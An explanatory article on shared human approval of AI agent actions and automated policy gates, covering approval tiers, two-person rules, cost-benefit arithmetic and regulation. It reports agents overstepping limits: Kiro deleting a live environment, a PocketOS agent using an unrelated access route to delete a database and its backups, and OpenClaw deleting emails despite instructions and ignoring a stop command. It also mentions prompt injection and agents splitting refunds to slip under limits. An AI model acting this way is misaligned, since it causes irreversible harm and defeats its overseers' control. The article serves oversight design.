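# Shared approval of AI agent actions and its interaction with automated policy gates

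## Agents, policy gates and approvals

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, such as programs that send email or change a database. Organisations now let agents change live systems, move money and release data. An action is consequential when its harm would be large or hard to reverse, and organisations often require two kinds of check before such an action runs. A policy gate is an automated check outside the agent that decides whether an action may run. An approval is an authorised person's recorded decision that one specific proposed action may run. Shared approval requires more than one person to approve the action.

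Suppose the order page of an online shop starts returning errors, and the engineer on call asks an agent to find and fix the fault. The agent reads the logs and finds that the structure of the production database (the live database of customers' orders) no longer matches what the shop's program requires. It proposes to delete the database and rebuild it from its definition files. This would probably clear the error, but it would also destroy every order since the last good backup.

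The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and recreate the whole environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that nobody else had to approve the change, although the division normally requires a second person's approval.

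Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the event to a misconfigured role, which it calls user error, and argues that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same trouble. It adds that the event affected only one cost-reporting service in one region. The two accounts differ little on approval controls, however. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards, which suggests that one engineer's permissions had been enough to allow the deletion.

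### From proposal to execution

Between the agent's proposal and the loss of the orders there are several steps, and an organisation can put a check at each.

The model first emits a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In the shop's case, the call names a "delete database" tool and gives the orders database as its target. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, such tools are often wrappers around interfaces that other programs already use, with a description added so that a model can find and call them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and then sends it calls. At this stage the call is only text and has not affected the database.

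A gate then evaluates the call. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), the gate is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tool server and applies rules to each call before forwarding it. Its three basic outcomes are "allow", which runs the action, "ask", which refers it to a person, and "deny", which refuses it. If several rules match, the most restrictive applies, so a call that meets both an "ask" rule for deletions and a "deny" rule for production systems is refused. If no rule matches, or the proxy cannot classify the tool with confidence, the outcome is "ask". Other gates may resolve these cases differently. Suppose the shop has set deletions in production to "ask".

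The gate now holds the call and sends a request to the approvers, who decide whether to allow it. The agent is the proposer, the party that asks for the action. The shop's approval rule sets how many approvers must agree and whether the engineer who gave the agent its task may be one of them. If they refuse, the gate blocks the call and the agent has to look for another repair.

If they agree, the component that carries out the action needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the database accepts as proof of the right to delete. The agent need not hold this credential. South describes an agent identifying itself to the tool server, which then makes its own authenticated request to the system behind it. When South wrote, MCP had not fully standardised that second request, and developers often built their own solutions. South also recommends that tool servers leave decisions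 about who may do what to a dedicated authorisation server, so that an organisation can manage its policy in one place.

All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the database. In April 2026, a coding agent found another way at PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jeremy Crane, in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access route that was unrelated to its task but allowed deletion, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider in nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and the latest backups, and the newest copy the company could recover was three months old. Crane complained that there was no confirmation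 step. The agent's call went straight to a system that accepted the credential, so nobody had a chance to refuse it.

### An instruction is not a gate

Telling the agent to ask first would be simpler than using the proxy. Summer Yue, who works on alignment and safety research at Meta, did that in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email and calendars. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

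The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. On Yue's real inbox, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages without showing her a plan. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Yue called it a rookie mistake. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that her post about the incident drew nearly 10 million views and that the case came up on the main stage of Mobile World Congress a few weeks later.

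Yue attributes the failure to the limits of the model's context window, the amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the window has to hold the data that the agent reads as well as the conversation, and a large inbox fills it. The software then compacts the older contents into a shorter version, which loses detail. Yue says that her instruction was lost this way, leaving the agent with the task of clearing the inbox but without the condition attached to it.

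When Yue confronted the agent, it replied that it had now written the condition into its memory file as a "hard rule". Text in that file survives compaction, so the change probably helps against this particular failure, but the model may still not follow the rule. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration, and when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That "confession" is not reliable evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since the model generated it after the event. It does suggest that the rules were still available to the agent, but they did not prevent the deletion.

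Yan opens with Yue's case and concludes that an instruction in natural language "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary". A gate, by contrast, does not depend on what the model's context window contains. If a proxy with an "ask" rule for deletions had stood between OpenClaw and the mail server, it would have held the first deletion until Yue answered, whether or not her instruction was still in the context window. This would have required someone to write the rule and the agent to have no way around the proxy.

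### Older forms of two-person control

The idea that one party should not be able to complete a dangerous action alone is much older than software agents. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is its strictest form. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives the purpose as making sure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical components, which covers blunders and sabotage alike. (The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced that instruction.)

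In a Minuteman missile crew, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The officers must then turn two launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another launch centre must do the same. Under Air Force policy, each of the two people is also expected to know the task well enough to detect a wrong step by the other. When approval is a button on a screen, people can easily approve an action without that knowledge. The missile crew has to establish only that the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. The approvers of the shop's database deletion have a harder job, because a genuine request from the agent may still be a bad idea.

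Banks use the same principle under the name maker–checker, or "four eyes". One employee, the maker, enters a transfer, and another, the checker, confirms it before the money moves. The rule makes it harder for an employee acting alone to steal, although two employees who collude can defeat it. A checker who compares the amount with the invoice will also catch a misplaced decimal point.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson formalised commercial practice for protecting the integrity of data, meaning its protection from corruption by mistake or malice. Military models had mostly dealt with secrecy. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change protected data only by running certified programs on it, and the system keeps a list of the permitted combinations of user, program and data. The model also applies separation of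 duties, the principle that no single party may both propose and authorise a sensitive action, by limiting who may change the list. A person who can certify a combination may not also run the program. The model carries over to agents fairly well. The tool server takes the place of the certified program and the gate's rules take the place of the list, so whoever operates the agent should not be able to rewrite those rules.

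The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both separation of duties and dual authorisation in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The separation-of-duties control, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, addresses the abuse of authorised privileges and includes ensuring that people who administer access do not also administer audit functions. The dual-authorisation control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised individuals to approve a privileged command before it executes. NIST gives insider threats as the reason and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. It also warns organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

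NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* also lists dual authorisation separately for changing a system's configuration, deleting or destroying backups, and wiping storage media. Deleting and rebuilding the orders database would come close to a configuration change. If the backups were in the same storage, as they were at PocketOS, it would also count as deleting backups.

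Dual authorisation also protects against stolen passwords, although the guidance on it does not mention them. An intruder who controls one employee's account can supply only one of the two approvals. An attacker can take control of an agent much as they can of an account. Tom's Hardware points out that an email in Yue's inbox could have contained a prompt injection, which is text an attacker writes so that a model will treat it as an instruction. The agent would then be working for the attacker with its owner's permissions, and a second party who had not read the email would be in a better position to object.

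### What a gate and a person can each judge

In older human controls, one person checked another's requests and could keep up because both worked at human speed. Agents can produce requests far faster than a bank clerk can, which is a large part of the case for automated gates. However, gates and human approvers examine different material, so a gate does not simply do the approver's job faster.

A gate can use only what its rules can represent, such as the name of the tool, the target, the sum of money or the account. Within those limits a fixed rule is consistent, treating every deletion the same way at any hour. Deleting the shop's database would be a disaster if the last three nightly backups had failed without anyone noticing, but routine cleanup if the team had moved all orders to a new system last week and left the old database empty. Neither fact appears in the tool call, so the gate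 returns "ask" in both cases unless somebody has written a rule that looks it up.

Gates that rely on a classifier are less consistent. Yan's proxy uses a language model to sort tools by what they do, such as deleting or spending, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. The test set contained 100 tools that were not used to tune the classifier and deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The classifier matched the human labels exactly for 69.0% of these tools and agreed on the main action for 90.0%. It labels each tool as a whole and does not inspect the arguments of individual calls, so it could not distinguish deleting a scratch copy from deleting the orders database. The same description may also get different labels on different runs, and a confident but wrong label can lead the proxy to apply the wrong rule.

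An approver can ask the engineer why a restart would not be enough, call whoever manages the backups, or notice that the proposed repair does not fit the fault, without anyone having to anticipate these questions and write rules for them. But approvers get tired, and their decisions vary from person to person and from hour to hour. South expects that as agents spread, users will face thousands of authorisation requests and start approving them by reflex.

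Yan's experiment offers some evidence that people can approve actions a gate has held for review, even when those actions overreach. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set standing rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. In that group, 148 of the overreaching actions ran, 15 automatically under "allow" rules and 133 because a participant approved them after the gate held them. The participants were lay people deciding alone in a simulation, so the result is weak evidence about how two database engineers would review a proposed deletion.

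## Which actions need more than one person's approval

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls a day, most of which only read a log or edit a draft. Two people can't review every call carefully, so an approval rule has to be limited to actions that could cause large or hard-to-reverse harm. Whoever writes the rule can define these actions more exactly using four properties: the size of the possible loss, whether anyone can undo the action, whether it reaches outside the organisation, and how often the agent does it.

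The loss includes money, records, hours during which customers cannot place orders, and harm to people who never dealt with the agent. Reversibility depends on both the command and the state of the system. With a tested backup from an hour ago, the online shop could undo the deletion of its orders database the same morning, but PocketOS could not, because it lost its latest backups along with the database. An action that reaches outside the organisation is usually harder to undo, since the recipient of a mistaken payment or a leaked customer list may refuse to help. Frequency matters because an agent can repeat a small mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

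Published lists of factors mostly match this one. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for checking agents' actions in finance before they take effect. According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), the framework's factors are reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. (Boksic writes for a company that sells software for monitoring calls between programs.) Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, gives a shorter list in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Neither list includes frequency. SAFR's anomaly factor would probably catch a sudden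 burst of refunds, but it could miss refunds that add up slowly and steadily.

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop also lets an agent refund customers up to $50 without approval. One wrong refund is trivial, but an agent's mistakes are rarely independent. If it misreads the returns policy, or if customers discover a phrase that reliably gets it to grant refunds, it may make the same mistake every time. Four hundred wrong refunds of $45 would total $18,000, and no one would have reviewed any of them.

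A limit on each payment can also lead an agent to split a $500 refund into ten refunds of $50 to complete the task. The shop can address both problems by having the gate keep a running total and refer further refunds to a person once the day's total passes, say, $2,000. The total should cover the account that the money leaves, since separate totals for each agent would not trigger a referral if five agents each refunded $1,900.

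Other actions do no harm themselves but remove an obstacle to later harm. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money. But if the shop's software pays every approved invoice automatically, the next payment goes to the new account, and nobody questions it because the invoice is genuine. Switching off the nightly backup has no visible effect until someone deletes the database and there is no recent copy to restore.

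A workable rule is to rate a step by the loss from the worst action it makes possible without further approval. This covers changes to permissions, credentials, payees, backups, logs and the gate's own rules. NIST's separate dual-authorisation entries for configuration changes and backups fit this approach. The words "without further approval" keep the rule from covering almost everything. For example, if two people check the bank details against the supplier's contract before each large payment, an earlier change to those details needs less scrutiny.

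A rule that requires approval only for database changes would let an agent read confidential data without approval, even though nobody can undo a disclosure. If another company hosts the model, the data leaves the organisation as soon as the agent reads it, although a contract may cover this. Once the data is in the model's context window, any later call that sends something out can include it, even a web search containing a customer's name. A prompt injection could contain instructions to make such a call.

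The shop could require approval when the agent reads customer records or when it sends them out of the company. Requiring it only for sending interrupts less work, but the gate then has to cover every outgoing channel. As a compromise, the gate could record that the agent has read customer records and change outgoing calls from "allow" to "ask" for the rest of the session. An agent has to read a customer's record to answer her question, but a person should review a request for 100,000 records wherever the records are going.

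### Rules about effects

A rule that listed tool names would handle these cases badly. If the shop requires two approvals for a tool called "delete database", the agent may still be able to delete the same orders with a general tool that runs any database command. An "update" can also destroy data by overwriting every customer's address with a blank. The agent can send data out in a calendar invitation or a support ticket as well as in an email. The list also goes out of date whenever a tool server adds or renames a tool.

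It is better to write the rule in terms of effects, such as money or data leaving the company, or records being destroyed. For example, "Two people must approve any action that destroys records the shop cannot restore within a day" stays valid when the tools change, and a manager who has never seen the list of tools can judge whether it is sensible.

SAFR appears to take this approach. Boksic notes that the paper describes agents' actions and financial outcomes and never uses the word "API" (an interface through which programs call each other). But he points out that an agent's action in these systems is in practice an API call, so somebody still has to work out what effects each call has.

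Rules about effects can fail when a classifier identifies each action's effect, because it will sometimes be wrong. The most reliable place to detect an effect is usually the system in which it happens. If every outgoing payment passes through one bank interface, a check there covers all of them, whichever tool started the payment.

### Tiers of approval

Organisations can turn these judgements into a few tiers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud division, has three. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and go ahead with the operator's knowledge. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and need explicit human approval. AWS recommends writing the tiers in Cedar, a language for access rules, so that a gateway enforces them before the agent can act. It also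 recommends automatically filtering out requests that break policy, so that people review only the ambiguous ones.

AWS has no tier for several approvers. Its guidance does mention secondary reviewers, but they step in when the first reviewer is unavailable, so one person still decides. A fourth tier is a natural extension. For the shop, the result might look like this:

| Tier | What the gate does | Examples | Reason |
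|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Allows the action | Read the error logs; restart a test server | No lasting effect |
| Notify | Allows the action and tells the engineer on call | Return the order page to yesterday's version | The engineer can reverse it in minutes |
| One approver | Holds the action for one person | Refund $800; email 300 customers | Hard to undo, but the loss is limited |
| Several approvers | Holds the action for two or more people | Delete the live database or its backups; change a supplier's bank details; edit the gate's rules | The loss is large and permanent, or the step makes such a loss possible |

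The notify tier suits only actions that someone can reverse after reading the notice. If an agent deletes the backups, for example, notifying someone afterward is too late to help.

An action's tier can also change over time. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly fast paths and slow paths* (2026) describes "fast paths", on which an agent acts within limits that somebody has authorised in advance. Operators can tighten or withdraw this authority in response to what the agent does. An agent that has safely restarted the order page for months might lose that authority if it restarts the page eleven times in one day.

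AWS cites Kiro, the coding agent in the December 2025 incident, as an example of its tiered model. Kiro has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, and an autopilot mode, which grants full autonomy for trusted workflows. These modes are coarser than tiers, because supervised mode requires review of even harmless edits, while autopilot would let the agent delete things without review. Each mode on its own is close to the uniform oversight that AWS's guidance warns against.

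Whoever sets up the tiers also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. AWS advises a timeout, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The safe default depends on the action. For a proposed deletion, it is refusal, but if the agent is halfway through moving the shop's orders from one database to another, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing.

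### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help to decide where the lines between tiers should go. Let p be the chance that a request of a given kind is harmful, L the loss if a harmful request runs, and c the catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L per request. A review prevents a fraction c of that loss, so it is worth requiring when

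p × L × c > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong refusals

Suppose that one in a thousand of the agent's requests to change the live database is harmful, and that a harmful change costs the shop $200,000. The expected loss is $200 per request, and a reviewer who catches half of the harmful requests saves $100 of it. Fifteen minutes of an engineer's time might cost $25, and the delay $15. If the reviewer also refuses 2% of sound requests, and each wrong refusal costs $500, that adds $10 per request. The review then costs $50 per request, half of what it saves.

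If the reviewer is tired or hurried and catches only 5% of harmful requests, the benefit falls to $10 and the shop loses $40 on every review. The break-even catch rate is 25%. The possible loss is $200,000 in both cases, so a large possible loss is not enough to justify a review. The organisation also needs a rough estimate of how often its reviewers catch bad requests.

The value of a second approver depends on how much they raise the catch rate. If the first approver catches half of the harmful requests and the second catches half of those that the first missed, the combined rate is 75%. The extra 25 percentage points save $50 per request, which just covers the $50 cost of a second review. With a possible loss of $1 million, the same second approver would save $250 per request. But if the two tend to overlook the same things, and the second catches only a tenth of what the first missed,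 the gain is five points. The possible loss then has to exceed $1 million before the second review saves more than it costs, which is a good reason to keep the top tier small.

L should be the loss that remains after any recovery. If the shop kept deleted databases for a week before erasing them, a wrong deletion might cost $5,000 in downtime instead of $200,000 in lost orders, and even a perfect reviewer would save only $5 per request. Making an action reversible is often cheaper than reviewing it, so it is worth considering before adding an approver.

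The chance of harm is probably the hardest number to estimate. If an agent has made 1,000 changes without harm, the true chance could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), three times the figure in the example. A new model or tool makes even that record a poor guide, which is a reason to include novelty and uncertainty among the factors. The gate also changes the share of harmful requests among those that reach reviewers, lowering it by refusing plainly harmful requests first and raising it by letting routine requests run without review.

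The calculation treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $200 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200, but a company that could not survive the larger loss may reasonably require several approvers whatever the result. L should also include losses that fall on customers, which a company has an incentive to leave out. Pan adds that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewers rarely intervene, but he thinks a bank should be able to explain what risk it controls.

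### What reviewers cost

Pan also argues that requiring approval too broadly can undermine the efficiency that automation is meant to bring. He cites a figure from the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* and excludes fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In banking customer service, tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) "frequently" make up only 20 to 25% of variable costs. Writing code uses many more tokens, so oversight would probably account for a smaller share there. McKinsey does not explain how it arrived at the figures.

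Oversight can make up a large share of the cost without being expensive if tokens are cheap. In another example from the article, using a conversational agent to sign up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and signing up 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so the additional customers cost about $2 each. If oversight made up 70 to 75% of that, it would cost about $1.50 per customer. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of such runs, so each review would cost roughly $7 to $15.

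This estimate combines figures from separate examples, so it could be far off. It suggests that these reviews are quick checks, much cheaper than a $50 review of a database change. If each one needed a second reviewer at the same price, variable costs would rise by 70 to 75%.

In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents. McKinsey advises redesigning workflows so that they produce fewer exceptions and simpler reviews. That would reduce the number of reviews without requiring anyone to review faster.

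### What law and guidance require

If the law requires an approval, an organisation must obtain it regardless of its own calculation. But only one provision in the European Union's AI Act and the main Singaporean guidance on agents clearly calls for two people. It covers a narrow use of AI and does not apply yet.

That provision is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended in July 2026. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If an agent at a stadium could lock a turnstile when the system recognised a banned visitor, the stadium would have to stop the agent from locking it until two such people had confirmed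 the match. They would have to confirm the visitor's identity, but the article does not require them to agree that locking the turnstile is wise.

A recital to the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from one or more organisations and to include the person operating the system. Article 14(5) exempts systems for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date.

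For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires only that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. For these systems, the article doesn't set a number of overseers or require someone to approve each action beforehand. An agent that scored loan applicants would probably fall under these rules, because credit scoring is a high-risk area, but the shop's database agent probably would not.

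The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators might test for human oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist could show that two people signed off on a biometric match, but not that they checked it separately.

Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2025) proposed guidelines on the risks of AI, including agents, for all financial institutions. The draft's controls included human oversight, and their strength depended on the impact and complexity of each use of AI and how much the institution relied on it. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that institutions should meet the first expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest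 by 7 October 2028, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the expectations on human control are in the later phase, and that credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter controls than most uses. Both newspapers describe human oversight in general terms, and neither mentions a second approver.

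SAFR deals with individual actions. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Under the framework, a proposed action can run automatically, run with a flag for monitoring, go to a person for review, or be refused, according to Fintech News Singapore. These outcomes amount to allow, ask and deny, plus something like AWS's notify tier.

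According to Boksic, the paper criticises current practice, in which an escalation may be only an email alert with no deadline or audit record. The published descriptions refer to "human review" but don't give a number of reviewers. SAFR is also optional. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations.

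Singapore's January 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI applies beyond finance. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Mondaq's *Singapore's agentic AI framework practical guidance for market entry* adds that the framework recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Neither summary specifies a number of approvers. Requiring two people to approve the deletion of its database would be the shop's own choice, and NIST's dual-authorisation control would be a closer model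 for that than any of these AI rules.

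## Who may approve and how many must agree

Suppose the shop requires two people to approve any deletion of its live database. It still has to decide who may approve, whether the engineer who gave the agent its task can be one of the two, and what happens if one of them refuses or neither answers.

### The parts of an approval rule

Several companies document the approval rules built into their products. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* covers actions in an online payments account, such as refunds and changes of bank details, and has special provisions for agents. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* covers administrator settings in Workspace, Google's office software. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a similar feature for a fixed list of cloud operations. In AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025), a draft user guide, the listed operations all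 concern access to specially protected backups.

| Part of the rule | Stripe | Google | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve | Named team members, or everyone with a chosen role | Super administrators, and administrators with the right privileges | Members of a named team of 3 to 20 |
| Approvals needed | One | One | Two or more, as the team's threshold requires |
| Time limit | 14 days | 3 days | 24 hours |
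| If nobody answers | The request expires | The request expires | Silence counts as a refusal |
| After enough approvals | The action runs automatically | The change takes effect automatically | The operation runs automatically, with the requester's permissions |

Google generally requires a reviewer to have the privilege to make the change as well as the privilege to review it, which makes it more likely that the reviewer understands the setting. Stripe lets the account's administrators choose the reviewers, so they could allow every support specialist to review refunds.

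The number in an approval rule can mean different things in different products. Stripe's "two-party" approval involves a requester and one reviewer. North Pole Security, a software company, counts the requester as the first approver, so a setting of 2 also means the requester and one other person. AWS counts only approvals, so a threshold of two involves three people if the requester is not on the approval team. An organization that wants two people to check its agent's proposals should therefore find out whether its software counts the requester.

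The effect of a k-of-n approval threshold also depends on n, the number of people entitled to approve. If the shop has three approvers and needs all three, no deletion can go ahead while one of them is on holiday. AWS recommends requiring fewer approvals per request than the team has members. Requests can still stall if approvers change jobs or stop reading the emails. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test approvals that administrators can run to check whether approvers still respond.

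A simple count treats approvers as interchangeable, but the shop might want one approver who understands the database and one who is responsible for the orders in it. Suppose it has two database engineers and three sales managers. If any two of the five can approve, there are ten possible pairs, including three pairs of managers who may know nothing about databases. Requiring one engineer and one manager leaves six pairs. AWS's feature supports only a count, so it could not enforce this requirement within one team.

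Approvers can work in parallel or in sequence. AWS notifies the whole team at once, and its *How Multi-party approval works* gives the example of a team of five with a threshold of three. The operation runs as soon as the third approval arrives, without waiting for the other two people. Working in sequence is slower, but it saves effort when the first reviewer refuses. If a database engineer refuses a request because there is no good backup, the sales manager never has to consider it. But if the engineer approves, the manager may assume that the technical questions are settled.

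If only approvals are counted, a refusal has the same effect as not responding. When three of five approvers must agree, the action can still run after two refuse. In general, when k of n approvers must agree, n − k + 1 refusals make approval impossible, which is three in this case. The alternative is a veto, where one refusal ends the request. A veto makes sense for deleting a database, because one approver may know that last night's backup failed when the majority do not. However, it also lets one overcautious person block a necessary repair. As a compromise, a refusal could pause the request until the other approvers have read the reason for it. They should also see earlier refusals of the same proposal, or an agent could keep resubmitting it until it reached more lenient approvers.

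Agents can need approval well before the products' long default time limits expire. An engineer whose order page is down cannot wait 14 days, or even 24 hours, so the shop needs approvers on call. AWS advises against using its feature for operations that must run immediately. In Google's system, a pending request also blocks new requests that conflict with it, so an unanswered one can hold up other changes for three days unless the requester cancels it.

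### Identifying the proposer

Stripe does not let a user approve their own request, and Google sends the request to another administrator. Such a rule is easy to apply when a person proposes the action, but when an agent proposes it on somebody's behalf, the organisation has to decide whether the proposer is the agent, the person who instructed it, or both.

Suppose a support worker tells the shop's agent to refund a customer $800, and the refund needs one approval. If the shop treats only the agent as the proposer, the support worker can approve the refund herself. Her approval is still a useful check on the agent, because she would probably notice if it had picked the wrong customer or typed $8,000. But if she has misread the returns policy, she is likely to misread it again when she approves, and if she is stealing from the shop, she will approve the theft.

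A Stripe account with a single team member can have two-party rules only for actions taken with an agent's own access key, because Stripe regards the key as an "independent actor" from the administrator. The sole administrator can then approve what her own agent proposes, so only one of the two parties is human.

The shop could instead treat the support worker as the proposer and the agent as her tool. She can then no longer approve the refund, but the rule does not exclude the agent. If the agent has its own account with permission to approve refunds, it can approve the one she proposed, and again only one person will have considered it.

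A rule that requires one approval guarantees a second human judgement only if the approval must come from a person other than the one who instructed the agent. If the rule requires two people, the shop could let the support worker who instructed the agent be one of them, since the other would have to be someone else. The rule is clearer when written as the number of people who must agree *besides* whoever gave the agent its task.

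On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many companies keep their programs' code, a person who asks the Copilot coding agent for a change cannot supply a required approval for it. Copilot submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it becomes part of the program. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number". Another version of GitHub's guidance specifies that this rule applies to the person who asked for the pull request, who can still press the approve button. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure "an independent review before merge".

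It can be hard to say who gave an agent its task. One engineer may assign the work, and another may redirect it with a comment. GitHub also lets people add their own changes to Copilot's pull request, so a colleague who rewrote half of it would be reviewing partly her own work. For an agent that starts on a schedule or in response to an alarm, the closest equivalent to an assigner is the person who set up the trigger. A cautious rule would bar anyone whose instructions or edits shaped the proposed action from approving it. In a small team, this may leave nobody to approve, and the team would have to bring in an outsider or accept a weaker check.

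### The Amazon incidents

The December 2025 interruption of AWS Cost Explorer, Amazon's cost-reporting service, shows how a gap in the approval rules for people can also apply to an agent. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that AWS treated AI tools such as Kiro as an extension of the operator, so Kiro could act without a second person's approval because the engineer using it could.

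Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But the engineer using Kiro is normally the one who answers that request, so the default would not have provided a second person's judgement.

Several employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if something went wrong outside AWS. Amazon acknowledges the first incident, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

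Amazon then made peer review mandatory, but The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covered access for an agent. It is also unclear what the peer must review. If a colleague approves an engineer's access to the live system in the morning and the engineer's agent proposes a deletion in the afternoon, no colleague has reviewed the deletion. Reviewing each change would close that gap but take more of the reviewers' time. Quinn (2026), a critic of Amazon's response, objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that peer review depends on the engineers whom Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

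In March 2026 a separate dispute arose over Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The newspaper saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was removed before the meeting.

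The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a newspaper report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code changes. Fortune (2026) describes this requirement as one of the additional guardrails that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, planned to introduce through a meeting.

Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial assertions. It also says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

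NDTV later reported, citing a Business Insider article based on internal documents, that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, requiring engineers to get two reviews of a change before deploying it. This does not necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the rule could apply to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI.

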